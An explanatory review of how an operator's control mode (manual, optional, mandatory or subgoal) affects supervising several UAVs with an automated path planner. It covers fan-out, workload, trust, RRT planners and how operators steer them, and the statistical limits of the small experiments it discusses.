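# How an operator's control mode changes the use of an automated path planner for several UAVs

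## What does it mean to share route planning for several UAVs with a planner?

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board, but a person on the ground still has to decide where it goes. In the 2000s a single military UAV needed several people, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) began to study how one operator could supervise several UAVs. Part of the solution is an automated planner, software that takes a UAV's position, its destination and the areas it must avoid, and computes a path. The system's designer must decide how much of the route the operator may, or must, leave to the planner. This rule is called the control mode. A small body of experiments, nearly all in simulators, compares control modes by their effects on operators' workload, performance and trust in the planner.

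Sharing route planning in this way requires an autopilot to fly the aircraft. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes the earlier change from joystick control, where a person holds the aircraft's attitude and altitude by hand, to supervisory control, where the operator sets waypoints (points on a map) and the UAV flies between them on its own.

### One no-fly zone, four control modes

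Suppose one operator has four drones in the air, each on its way to photograph a different building. The authorities then close a circle of airspace that the third drone's route crosses. The control mode determines what happens next.

| Control mode | What the operator does | What the planner does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Places every waypoint of the detour and sends the route | Computes no route |
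| Optional | Draws the detour or asks the planner for one | Computes a detour if the operator calls it |
| Mandatory | Requests a route, inspects it, then accepts it or requests another | Computes every route |
| Subgoal | Marks a point or region that the drone should pass through | Connects the drone, the subgoal and the destination by a path clear of the zone |

In manual mode the operator spends time on geometry, such as noticing that a straight leg between two waypoints clips the edge of the circular zone. In mandatory mode the operator spends that time judging the planner's path, and can't simply drag away a corner they dislike. In optional mode the operator first decides whether the planner is worth using. In subgoal mode the operator can act on information the planner lacks without drawing the whole detour. For example, if there's a crowd south of the zone, the operator can direct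 the planner to go north.

Mehta, Ton and colleagues (2015) describe a subgoal interface in *Human-assisted RRT for Path Planning in Urban Environments*. The operator touches a map to mark points and streets that the route must include and areas it must avoid. They credit the idea of required points and areas to two MIT theses, Caves (2010), *Human-automation collaborative RRT for UAV mission path planning*, and Griner, *Human-RRT collaboration in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle mission path planning*. In both theses, operators had several ways of working with the same kind of planner, a Rapidly exploring Random Tree (RRT), which finds a path by growing a tree towards randomly sampled points.

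### Which way, which vehicle, and when

Choosing the detour is path planning, deciding which drone photographs which building is task allocation, and deciding when each drone arrives is scheduling. In flight, these decisions affect one another. If the detour delays the third drone by ninety seconds and it misses its slot over the building, the operator has to ask for a later slot or hand the building to another drone, which then needs a new path.

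Experiments differ in which of these jobs they automate, and a finding about one job may not apply to another. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, separate the jobs by drawing UAV control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next handles navigation, including routes, arrival times and threat areas, and the outermost manages the mission and its payload. When an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to fly the aircraft has little attention left for anything else. In their experiment, an autopilot flew the UAVs, which took off with targets and routes already set, and operators changed a route by hand when something unexpected happened. The experimenters varied only how the software helped with the schedule. Their "manual" condition showed the schedule as a text table, and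 the name doesn't refer to who drew the routes.

An older way to describe this sharing is by level of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a scale of ten levels on which the machine does progressively more. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, gives a later version by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the operator approves (management by consent), and at level 6 it carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time (management by exception). At level 10 it decides and acts without the human. Control modes don't correspond exactly to these levels. A mandatory planner could be at level 5 or level 6, depending on whether it waits for approval.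 Optional mode lets the operator move between levels from one route to the next. In subgoal mode the operator contributes before the computer suggests anything, and no level on the scale describes that.

### Why planning by hand limits the number of drones

People solve complex problems serially, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) observe in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Planning four routes by hand is easy enough if the problems arrive one at a time. An operator can switch quickly between UAVs, but if two of them need a new route in the same minute, one has to wait. Chen and colleagues' review found that, in many cases, the more manual operation a task demanded, the fewer vehicles one person could supervise effectively. The number of UAVs per operator ranged from 1 to 12 in the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, which involved different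 degrees of autonomy.

The usual estimate is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related the number of robots to how long each stays active and how long each interaction takes. In the form that Cummings and Mitchell use, neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below some threshold, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up:

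fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly acceptably on its own for 180 seconds, and drawing a new route for it takes the operator 60 seconds. Fan-out is then 180/60 + 1 = 4, because the operator has just enough time to serve three other drones while the first flies alone. If a planner cuts the interaction to 20 seconds, fan-out rises to 180/20 + 1 = 10. But if the operator then spends 40 seconds studying each route before accepting it, the interaction again takes 60 seconds and fan-out returns to 4. A planner raises capacity only to the extent that it shortens the whole interaction, including checking, or lengthens the time the drone needs no attention.

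The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT), the time a vehicle spends in trouble before anyone deals with it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The vehicle waits partly because the operator is busy with another one and partly because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. In the example above, 60 seconds of waiting reduces capacity from 4 drones to 180/120 + 1 = 2.5.

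In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people supervised four simulated UAVs on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a real UAV. Each did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13, using one of four versions of the scheduling aid. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits that occurred because the operator hadn't noticed a UAV needed attention averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits in the formula reduced predicted capacity in the harder session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the aid.

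The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Even there, unnoticed problems reduced the predicted capacity by about a third. More help didn't always shorten waits. Users of one version, which highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the UAVs and built up long queues.

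I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

Only three people used each version of the aid, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Everyone had four UAVs throughout, so the 67% is a drop in the limit the formula predicts, not an observed drop in how many UAVs an operator could handle. The largest wait also rests on an inference, because the experimenters counted an operator as unaware if a UAV had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. Someone who had seen the problem and was still thinking about it would probably have been counted as unaware too. *Operator Scheduling Strategies* evidently describes the same 12-person experiment, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

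### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that a task makes on the operator. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the operator. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire, has people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Another measure, percent busy time, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is the time the operator spends actively engaged in a task, divided by the total time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse when percent busy time was above 70%. The measure is coarse because it counts a minute spent drawing a detour the same as a minute spent trying to understand the planner's detour.

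A secondary task measures the operator's spare attention. In the four-UAV experiment, simulated commanders sent questions through a chat window during the mission. Slow or missing answers suggest that the main task is using up the operator's attention.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the no-fly zone example, the operator has to see the circle on the map, then realise that the third drone's route crosses it, then foresee that a detour will make the drone late. Experimenters often test this by freezing the simulation, hiding the display and asking the operator questions. Awareness can drop when the operator is overloaded or bored from having too little to do, so a low workload score is not necessarily a good sign.

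### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. Chen and colleagues take their definition from Lee and See (2004), for whom it is roughly the belief that an agent will help you reach your goal when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is what the operator does with the planner's output. The two can come apart: an operator may distrust a route and accept it anyway because three other drones are waiting, or trust the planner and still draw the route by hand to stay in charge. A questionnaire about trust can't settle how people will use the planner, and a log of accepted routes can't settle what they think of it. (Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly, for the assumption that all is well while the alarm is silent.)

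Over-reliance is accepting the planner's output when it is wrong or worse than the alternative. Under-use is ignoring or overriding the planner when its output would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these misuse and disuse, and many later papers keep their terms. To distinguish both from sensible behaviour, Chen and colleagues propose that the operator should step in when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the system's. This test works well for a question such as "is this a tank?", but it is harder to apply to routes, because two routes can both avoid the no-fly zone and differ in length, risk or something the planner doesn't score.

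### Where one-to-many supervision stands in 2026

Recent work has gone from four UAVs to fleets of 15, still in simulation. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, inspected a simulated city block through a mixed-reality headset that shows the drones over a miniature 3D model. Software assigns each drone a building surface and finds its path. The pilot can leave a drone to the software, place waypoints for the software to connect, or fly the drone with the sticks, which the study calls "manual" control. In the terms used above, this arrangement is an optional mode with subgoals available.

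They estimated a fan-out of 10.6 drones by dividing the average time between interventions on each drone, about 263 seconds, by the average length of an intervention, about 25 seconds. They didn't add 1 to the result because the 263 seconds already include the time spent on the drone. Rerouting a drone by waypoints took 51 seconds, while taking over by hand took 38. These interventions dealt with different problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that steering a planner isn't necessarily quicker than manual control.

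Each pilot then ran 7-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Their awareness of the drones' status, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.63 to 0.61. Workload on the Bedford scale, a ten-point rating of spare mental capacity, rose from 4.2 to 5.8 to 6.3. As the fleet grew, each drone covered fewer inspection points (39.6, 38.2 and 32.1), although the whole fleet covered more. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound that assumes reliable autonomy, and regard 5 to 10 drones as the practical range. Most of the professional pilots thought 5 was realistic for real flights, and one said they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

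These figures are rough because the missions were short and involved only six people. The pilots' descriptions of their tactics may be more useful for understanding control modes. With 5 drones, they stepped in more and rearranged routes to finish buildings sooner. With 15, several mostly left the drones to the software and reacted to alerts, although they had the same controls. One pilot instead placed waypoints before take-off, expecting the default routes to cause more trouble later.

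## How does a randomised planner find a path, and where can an operator steer it?

An operator's waypoint can speed up or slow down a planner, depending on how the planner searches. The two MIT theses and much of the later work on steering use the RRT, which *Rapidly-Exploring Random Trees* (LaValle, 1998) introduced for vehicles with limits on how they can move.

### Growing the tree

The third drone from the earlier example has to get round a closed circle of airspace. The tree starts as a single node at the drone's position. The planner picks a random point anywhere on the map, finds the node nearest to it, and tries to add a new node one fixed step from that node towards the random point. If the step would cross the circle, the planner discards it. Otherwise the new node joins the tree. The planner repeats this until a node lands close enough to the destination, then follows the branches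 back to the start to get the path.

```
tree = {start}
repeat up to N times:
    p    = random point on the map
    near = node of the tree closest to p
    new  = point one fixed step from near, towards p
    if the line from near to new is clear of obstacles:
        add new to the tree, with near as its parent
        if new is close enough to the goal:
            return the path from start to new
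report failure
```

The random point usually only sets a direction. The tree grows one step towards it, and the planner then picks another point. LaValle's version chooses a control input for the vehicle instead of adding a straight step, so every branch is a movement the vehicle can make. That matters for a fixed-wing drone, which can't turn on the spot.

An RRT spreads across the map because it picks a random point first and then the node nearest to it. A node at the edge of the tree has a lot of empty map that is closer to it than to any other node (its Voronoi region), so many of the random points fall there and the tree grows outwards. When LaValle simulated a simpler scheme, which picks a node at random and moves off in a random direction, the nodes formed a dense clump around the start.

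### Quick, crooked and different every time

An operator usually gets a path quickly because the planner only tests short steps for collisions and never works out the full shape of the free airspace. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives this speed as the reason planners of this type are so widely used.

Operators will also notice that the path is crooked. In LaValle's experiments on flat maps without obstacles, the path through the tree was on average 1.3 to 2.0 times as long as the best one. A second run on the same map can also give a different path, perhaps passing north of the no-fly zone instead of south. An operator who doesn't know about the random sampling could easily think the airspace had changed.

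Letting the planner run longer doesn't fix this. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that, under mild conditions, the best path in an RRT levels off at a quality that varies from run to run and is, with probability one, worse than optimal. The planner adds branches but never reconnects old ones. Restarting is more useful than waiting, because each run builds a new random tree and the operator can keep the best path.

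Karaman and Frazzoli's own variant, RRT*, does reconnect branches. When it adds a node, it checks nearby nodes, joins the new node to whichever gives the shortest route from the start, and then reroutes the neighbours through the new node where that shortens their routes. The path converges on the best one as samples are added, but no planner of this kind reaches the exact optimum in a finite number of steps, according to the survey *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020).

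RRT* takes longer than the plain RRT to find its shorter paths. In *Extended LASMP*, Bhattacharjee, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran both planners ten times in each of four simulated buildings, as baselines for their own method. RRT*'s paths were 20% to 37% shorter but took between 2.4 and 5.8 times as long to find. In the first building, RRT* took 15 seconds and the plain RRT took 2.6. An operator might accept the longer wait before take-off, but perhaps not with a drone ninety seconds from closed airspace.

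Malek, Danielson and Moreu (2024) use this variation in *Immersive Robot Programming Interface for Human-Guided Automation and Randomized Path Planning*. Their system runs RRT* several times and shows the resulting paths in an augmented-reality headset, where the user picks one by moving a hologram. In a demonstration with a robot arm, the user had four paths and judged one short and safe, one safe but longer, one doubtful and one out of the arm's reach. They didn't compare this with giving people a single path, so it is unknown whether the choice leads to better paths.

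An RRT is probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the chance that the planner hasn't found it approaches zero as it takes more samples. But the planner can't establish that no path exists, so an operator who has waited thirty seconds without an answer doesn't know whether the route is blocked or just narrow.

### What a subgoal changes

Random sampling is known to struggle in narrow passages, as *Hierarchical Sampling-based Planner with LTL Constraints and Text Prompting* (2025) notes, and these are also where an operator's subgoal can help most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two no-fly zones leave a gap covering 0.1% of the map. With uniform sampling, the planner needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of landing in the gap at least once. If the operator puts a subgoal in the gap and the planner draws 10% of its samples there, it needs only 29 samples for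 the same chance.

This arithmetic leaves out whether the tree can reach the gap. A sample in the gap extends the tree one step towards it from the nearest node, but if a no-fly zone lies between the two, the planner will eventually have to reject such steps. Until another branch reaches a place with a clear line to the gap, a tenth of the planner's samples achieve very little. Uniform sampling also does better than one in 1,000 suggests, because a random point on the far side can draw a branch through the gap. The operator's subgoal therefore makes samples land in the gap a hundred times more often, but does not necessarily make the planner find the path a hundred times faster.

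Designers often bias sampling towards the destination in the same way. The baseline planners in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison drew 10% of their samples at the goal. LaValle warned that too strong a bias gives the planner the same problem as potential-field methods, which pull a vehicle towards its goal and can leave it stuck behind an obstacle. A subgoal on the wrong side of a wall could have the same effect.

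### The steering tools in human-assisted RRT

The touch-screen interface of Mehta and colleagues has six tools for steering an RRT. Each acts on one of two lines in the pseudocode above, either the one that picks the random point or the one that tests whether a new node may join the tree.

| Tool | What the operator does | What changes in the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region to pass through | Touches a road or intersection | Sampling: most points come from the next intersection on the way there, then from the region itself |
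| Waypoint | Touches a point | Sampling: as above, then from a small circle around the point |
| Drawn trajectory | Draws a line on the map | Sampling: the planner treats the line as a series of waypoints and samples around each in turn |
| Closed road or intersection | Touches the road or intersection | Rejection: new nodes there don't join the tree |
| No-grow circle | Sets a centre and a radius | Rejection: new nodes inside the circle don't join the tree |
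| Risk map | Rates any of nine map cells as low, medium or high risk | Acceptance: the riskier the cell, the less likely the tree is to grow there |

The UAV flies along city streets at constant altitude and never over the buildings, so most of the map is obstacle. A standard RRT therefore wastes computation on blocked steps and on streets that lead nowhere. Even without the operator's help, Mehta and colleagues' planner samples mostly from intersections that have a clear line of sight to the tree. In their example, it covered more of the map in 100 seconds than the standard RRT did.

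The first tool deals with the unreachable gap by breaking the operator's subgoal into a chain of reachable ones. When the operator touches a distant street, the planner computes the shortest route to it through the street network and samples heavily from the first intersection on that route, which the tree can always reach in a straight line. Once the tree gets there, the planner recomputes the route and aims for the next intersection. This requires a complete map and a network of streets. Open airspace with a few no-fly zones has no such network, though a designer could build one.

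In the published pseudocode, the planner tests the whole step for obstacles, but it checks only the new node at the end of the step against the forbidden areas (closed roads and no-grow circles). A long step could therefore clip the edge of a circle, or jump across a small one, and still pass. The operator can lengthen the step with a slider to cover the map faster, which makes this more likely. A working system would need to test the whole step against the forbidden areas too.

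By design, a high rating on the risk map makes growth in a cell less likely without ruling it out, so the planner can still return a path through that cell. This suits an area where the drone might be seen. For a school that the drone must never fly past, the operator needs a no-grow circle.

Mehta and colleagues left experiments with people to future work. Their paper is evidence that an RRT can accept all these kinds of guidance, but it has no data on operators' workload, speed or errors. That data comes from the MIT theses, which tested people using an RRT.

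### When the guidance is wrong

*PoliMop* and *Extended LASMP*, both from 2026, address how firmly a planner should follow its guidance, a question the street planner mostly leaves open. *PoliMop*, a planner for mobile robots, first computes a rough guide path for a simplified robot and then draws some of its samples from the waypoints on that path. It always draws the rest from the whole map, so the search can leave the guide path if it is inaccurate. If the tree reaches a later waypoint first, the planner drops the earlier ones and takes the shortcut.

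The guide in *PoliMop* comes from software, but the same rule could apply to an operator's waypoints. It would be sensible to skip a waypoint that the operator placed as a hint about the way through, but not one where the drone has to photograph something. The planner can't distinguish the two unless the interface lets the operator mark which is which.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own method, the operator types or speaks an instruction such as "go up, then take left", and a language model turns it into a list of moves. For each move, the planner samples only from a box that extends from the tree in the commanded direction. It goes on to the next move when there is a clear line in that direction. The resulting trees had 93% to 99% fewer nodes than the plain RRT's. Computing time changed much less. The method was faster than the plain RRT in three buildings and slower in the fourth (7.6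 seconds against 5.5). The node counts probably overstate the improvement, because the method counts the goal as reached from 2 metres away, and in the first building the listed start and goal are only 2.9 metres apart in a straight line.

In a further test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues pointed the boxes in random directions instead of the commanded ones, and planning time in the first building rose from 2.4 seconds to 153. The plain RRT, which has no guidance, had taken 2.6 seconds there, so the commanded directions had saved almost no time. No real operator would steer at random, so 153 seconds is an extreme case, but it shows that when guidance replaces ordinary sampling, bad guidance can add far more time than good guidance saves.

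Their planner goes back to the plain RRT if the commands turn out to be infeasible. The proof that it will eventually find a path assumes either that the commands are good enough for the boxes to contain the way forward, or that some samples still come from the whole map. The tests were all in simulation, with no operators. On 100 deliberately faulty instructions, the language model picked out the navigation terms with 75% accuracy.

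### A planner that asks for help

With all the tools so far, the operator has to notice when the planner needs steering, which is hard to do for four drones at once. The planner in *Online, Interactive User Guidance for High-dimensional, Constrained Motion Planning* (Islam, Salzman and Likhachev, 2017) instead works alone and prompts the operator for guidance only when it stops making progress.

They demonstrated the idea on a simulated humanoid robot with 34 degrees of freedom, using Multi-Heuristic A*, a planner that searches systematically, guided by estimates of the remaining distance, instead of sampling at random. In the more successful of two versions, if the lowest estimate found so far hasn't fallen by more than a set amount over the last 50 search steps, the planner shows the user the pose in which the robot got stuck. The user then moves the robot into a pose it should pass through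 to get out. The planner starts an extra search towards that pose while the original search continues, and sets the suggestion aside once the original search makes progress again. If the suggestion doesn't help, the planner drops it and prompts the user for another.

On a walking course with a low beam, a narrow doorway and a high step, this version needed 5.4 suggestions per run on average, at about 14 seconds each. The run took 257 seconds, so the user was busy for a little under 30% of it. Of these suggestions, 26% were of no use, and the planner recovered by prompting the user again. Getting onto a ladder took 5 suggestions of about 5.5 seconds each. When Islam and colleagues let the planner continue unaided from the points where it had got stuck, it made no significant progress.

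It is uncertain how much of this applies to drones. Islam and colleagues expect the approach to work with other planners but tried only this one, and their testing with non-expert users was informal. An RRT would need its own test for being stuck, because a tree growing round a large no-fly zone may be making good progress even when it gets no closer to the goal for a while. A request every 48 seconds, the average on the walking course, would also be a heavy load for someone with four vehicles, although a drone's detour is far easier to plan than a humanoid's movement through a doorway. Requests would alert operators to problems they might otherwise miss, and in Cummings and Mitchell's four-UAV experiment, most of the waiting time came from problems that the operators hadn't noticed.

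Operators seem to like being asked for help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 staff and students watched a simulated ground robot explore four tunnels. They could place one waypoint in each tunnel, whenever they thought the robot was in difficulty. The robot never asked for help, but afterwards most participants said they would prefer it to, and the novices were especially keen.

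The value of the participants' help depended on their experience. Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each waypoint and measured the area the robot then explored. The robot covered significantly more with waypoints from the 5 experienced and 11 intermediate participants than it did alone. Waypoints from the 11 novices made no significant difference, although the novices who rated their confidence gave it 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced participants (6.8) and well above the intermediates (4.2). In the third tunnel, the robot did better without anyone's help.

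These comparisons are less reliable than their p-values would normally indicate, because the analysis appears to treat each person's four tunnels as independent observations. In the first tunnel, where the robot was going to get stuck in a narrow passage, novices and intermediates made the error of placing waypoints that sent it into one.

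## What did the experiments that varied the operator's control mode find?

Participants in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment could help the robot or leave it alone, but couldn't plan its whole route themselves. The two MIT theses, by Caves and Griner (2012), compared planning with an RRT to planning by hand in simulated UAV missions. Mary Cummings, who also worked on the four-UAV experiment about waiting times, supervised both theses. Neither settled whether the planner makes missions shorter, but both found that some ways of working with it have drawbacks.

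### Caves: more workload, no clear answer on time

Caves wanted to know whether someone supervising a team of UAVs could cope with an RRT's unpredictable paths. The obstacles changed during the missions, and their density varied.

Caves reports in the abstract that some RRT variants raised operators' ratings of their own workload. One would expect the ratings to fall, because the planner takes over the geometry. Since Caves reports a rise for only some variants, the extra effort probably came from how operators had to work with the planner, not simply from having one. The other variants may also have raised workload, but by too little to detect.

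The evidence didn't show whether using an RRT led to a better overall mission time than planning by hand. Mission time can hide a difference in planning time because it also includes flying. Suppose a drone circles until it receives a route for a 6 km leg, which it then flies at 15 metres per second. Drawing the route by hand takes the operator 60 seconds and getting one from the planner takes 20, but the planner's route is 10% longer. The extra 600 metres take 40 seconds to fly, so the drone arrives at the same time with either method. The planner still leaves the operator 40 more seconds for the other drones, but this can shorten the mission only if one of them was waiting.

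Averaging over sparse and dense obstacle fields can also hide an effect. A planner might save 40 seconds in a dense field, where a detour needs many waypoints, and lose 40 seconds in a sparse one, where a person quickly sees the way through. If half the missions were of each kind, the average difference would be zero. Caves varied the density, so the experiment could reveal such a pattern, but the abstract gives only the overall result.

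### Griner: the methods that operators liked and disliked

Griner describes her experiment as the second round of a project to design an interface for working with an RRT. Caves's thesis, two years earlier, was presumably the first. Operators completed missions in three modes, and Griner collected data on their performance, behaviour and opinions.

The operators clearly preferred some methods of working with the RRT to others. The mode that offered the preferred methods gave results similar to manual planning on most measures, while the mode with the least preferred methods gave significantly worse results. Griner, like Caves, couldn't say conclusively whether the RRT shortened missions, or whether it reduced the operator's workload.

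These results are stronger evidence that a bad interface does harm than that a planner helps. Even with the methods that people liked, the RRT had no clear overall advantage over drawing routes by hand. Adding a planner with the wrong method of control could leave operators worse off than having no planner.

It is less clear why operators did worse in one mode. Each mode combined several features, so comparing modes doesn't show which feature was responsible. The operators' preferences don't show this either. Operators may have disliked certain methods because those methods obstructed their work, or they may have done badly in that mode for some other reason and then blamed its tools.

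Neither abstract gives a result for an optional, mandatory or subgoal mode. The points and areas that Mehta and colleagues attribute to the theses are subgoals, but this doesn't show whether Griner's operators did well or badly in the mode that used them. The abstracts therefore support a claim about preferred and disliked methods, but not a ranking of the three control modes.

### How large a difference could an experiment miss?

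"No conclusive difference" can mean that two modes are about equally good, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. A reader needs the number of participants and how much their times varied to tell which. Both abstracts give the outcomes in words only, so the following calculation uses invented numbers.

Suppose n people each fly one mission by hand and one with the planner. For each person, take the difference between the two times, and let s be the standard deviation of those differences, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. Then, approximately:

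smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × s / √n

The term s / √n is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the average difference. By the usual convention, an average difference is significant if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were that large, only about half of all experiments would reach the threshold. For 80% of them to reach it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes it 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

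Let missions last about 10 minutes and let s be 2 minutes.

| Participants | Difference the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting | Chance of detecting a true saving of 1 minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 97 seconds | 35% |
| 24 | 69 seconds | 65% |
| 48 | 48 seconds | 92% |

With 12 participants, a planner that really cut a tenth off the average mission would fail to produce a significant result about two times in three. (The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups. A more exact calculation for 12 people gives 107 seconds instead of 97, and the last column already allows for this.)

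To show that two modes are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, perhaps those under 20 seconds. The whole confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would then have to lie between 20 seconds faster and 20 seconds slower. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself show that the modes are equally good.

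The same caution applies to Griner's comparison of two planner modes, one similar to manual planning and the other significantly worse. Suppose the disliked mode is 70 seconds slower than manual planning, the liked one is 30 seconds slower, and every comparison has a standard error of 30 seconds. Only the 70-second difference is significant. But the two planner modes differ by 40 seconds, which isn't significant either, so the data would show that the disliked mode is worse than manual planning but not that it is worse than the liked mode. Griner may well have tested that comparison directly, but the pattern in the abstract doesn't establish a difference between the two modes.

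### A planner that people could use but mostly didn't

*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports enough figures to do the same calculation on real data. The experiment is a clean comparison of manual mode with optional mode, although the planner wasn't an RRT and the robots weren't UAVs.

Participants had to get 10 simulated robots past obstacles to a goal area. They could control the robots only as a group, by listing behaviours such as moving north together, gathering or spreading out, and giving each a duration. Ten of the 21 participants always chose both the behaviours and the durations. The other 11 could do the same, or enter only the durations and let an algorithm find the best sequence of behaviours to fit them. Everyone had up to four minutes for each of 12 test maps, and Li and colleagues encouraged them to keep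 shortening the robots' paths after their first success.

The robots' total path length averaged 1,013 units in the group with the algorithm and 1,057 in the group without it, which wasn't a significant difference (p = 0.44). Average times were 176 and 184 seconds, also not significantly different. Both groups completed about three-quarters of the maps. The paper also reports "completion rates" of about a quarter, which appear to be the shares of maps that participants failed to complete. On a standard usability questionnaire, participants without the algorithm rated the system somewhat higher (75 versus 67), but this difference wasn't significant either.

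The p-value for path length matches the published spreads if these are standard errors. In that case, the 95% confidence interval runs from paths 15% shorter with the algorithm available to paths 7% longer, so the data don't show whether having it available shortens or lengthens paths. With groups of this size, the true difference would have to be about 15% for an 80% chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting a 5% difference would require almost 90 people in each group.

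The comparison has another weakness, which more participants wouldn't fix. People who had the algorithm used it for only 25% of their sequences on average, so the experiment measured the effect of having the algorithm available. That effect can be much smaller than the effect of using it when operators rarely choose it. If using the algorithm made a path 12% shorter, and people used it for a quarter of their paths, the group's average path length would fall by only 3%.

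Li and colleagues therefore also compared trials in which people used the algorithm with trials from the group that didn't have it. People who used it spent longer on each sequence (23.9 seconds versus 19.8) but tried fewer sequences (8.2 versus 9.6). They reached their first success sooner (139 seconds versus 158), although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

This second comparison measures use more directly but lacks the first's random assignment. Participants decided when to use the algorithm, and they may have chosen it for particular kinds of map. The analysis also appears to treat the trials as independent, although the same 21 people produced all of them, so the p-values are probably too low.

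The most encouraging result has a similar problem. Participants who used the algorithm for more than 18% of their sequences produced shorter paths than everyone else. Li and colleagues attribute this to the strategies these participants had developed for working with the algorithm. But someone who works out a good strategy for an awkward tool might also have found short paths without it.

### Why might a planner fail to beat planning by hand?

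Operators may spend the saved time checking the path, keep asking for a better one, or lose the route they had in mind. These explanations of the theses' results fit the way an RRT works, but they are conjectures because the abstracts by Caves and Griner report no measurements of them.

The most obvious drawback of an unpredictable path is that the operator has to check it. An operator who draws a route knows why each waypoint is there, but a route from an RRT may bend only because of the random samples, and the operator has to look at every bend to find out. The higher workload ratings that Caves found are consistent with this. But Griner's preferred mode also used an RRT, and its results were similar to those of manual planning on most measures. If checking an RRT's paths always added a lot of work, that mode should have had worse results, unless the planner saved about as much effort elsewhere.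 The amount of added work probably depends on how the operator uses the planner.

The timings from Li and colleagues are weak evidence of whether participants checked the algorithm's answers. Participants took about 4 seconds longer over a sequence when they used the algorithm, but it needed 2 to 8 seconds to compute an answer, so the computing time alone could explain the difference.

Repeated requests could take even more time than checking. An RRT returns a different path each time, so an operator who dislikes the first one has a reason to ask again. Suppose that requesting and judging a path takes 15 seconds, and that the operator finds one path in four acceptable. The operator then needs an average of four requests, or 60 seconds, which is as long as drawing the route by hand took in the earlier example. In 32% of cases (0.75⁴), the first four paths are all unacceptable and the planner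 takes longer than drawing. If half the paths were acceptable, the average would be 30 seconds. The planner's value therefore depends heavily on how particular the operator is, and a mode that lets people repair a nearly acceptable path would avoid most of the repetition.

The lower number of attempts in Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't count against this explanation. Their algorithm looks for the best sequence instead of sampling at random, so operators had little reason to send it the same request twice, and the result can't show what people do when every request produces something new.

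Losing the intended route is a separate problem, because it can happen even when the planner's path is good. An operator may want to go north of a no-fly zone to keep two drones apart. If the planner's path goes south and the interface has no way to change that, the operator has to give up the northern route or keep requesting paths until one goes north. This would explain why operators liked some methods much more than others. Mehta and colleagues cite two other studies in which people strongly preferred interaction methods that let them express their intent. Li and colleagues noticed that a few participants fixed the first behaviours and durations themselves, to set the robots' direction, and let the algorithm fill in the rest. They consider this an effective way to use the algorithm on difficult maps.

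Griner's results fit this explanation at least as well as the other two, but only if the preferred methods were the ones that let operators set the direction. Operators could equally prefer certain methods because they give a faster response or take fewer clicks.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by recording how long each path stays on the screen before the operator accepts it, how many paths the operator requests, and on which side of each obstacle the operator wanted the UAV to pass. It could also fix the planner's random numbers in half the missions, so that the same request always returns the same path. Operators would then have no reason to repeat a request, and they might gradually learn what to expect and check less. If they still did worse with the planner than by hand, and mainly when its path passed an obstacle on the side they hadn't wanted, the most likely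 cause would be the loss of their intended route.

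## Does steering a planner work better than planning by hand or leaving it alone?

An operator steers a planner by giving it a constraint or a piece of information and letting it compute the rest. To judge whether steering is worth the effort, researchers need to compare it with both people planning by hand and the planner running alone. Few experiments include both comparisons.

It isn't obvious that steering should help. Suppose a planner gives every possible route x a score f(x) and finds the best one in the set X of all routes. If the operator insists on a waypoint, the planner has to choose from the smaller set C of routes that pass through it, so

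best f(x) in C ≤ best f(x) in X

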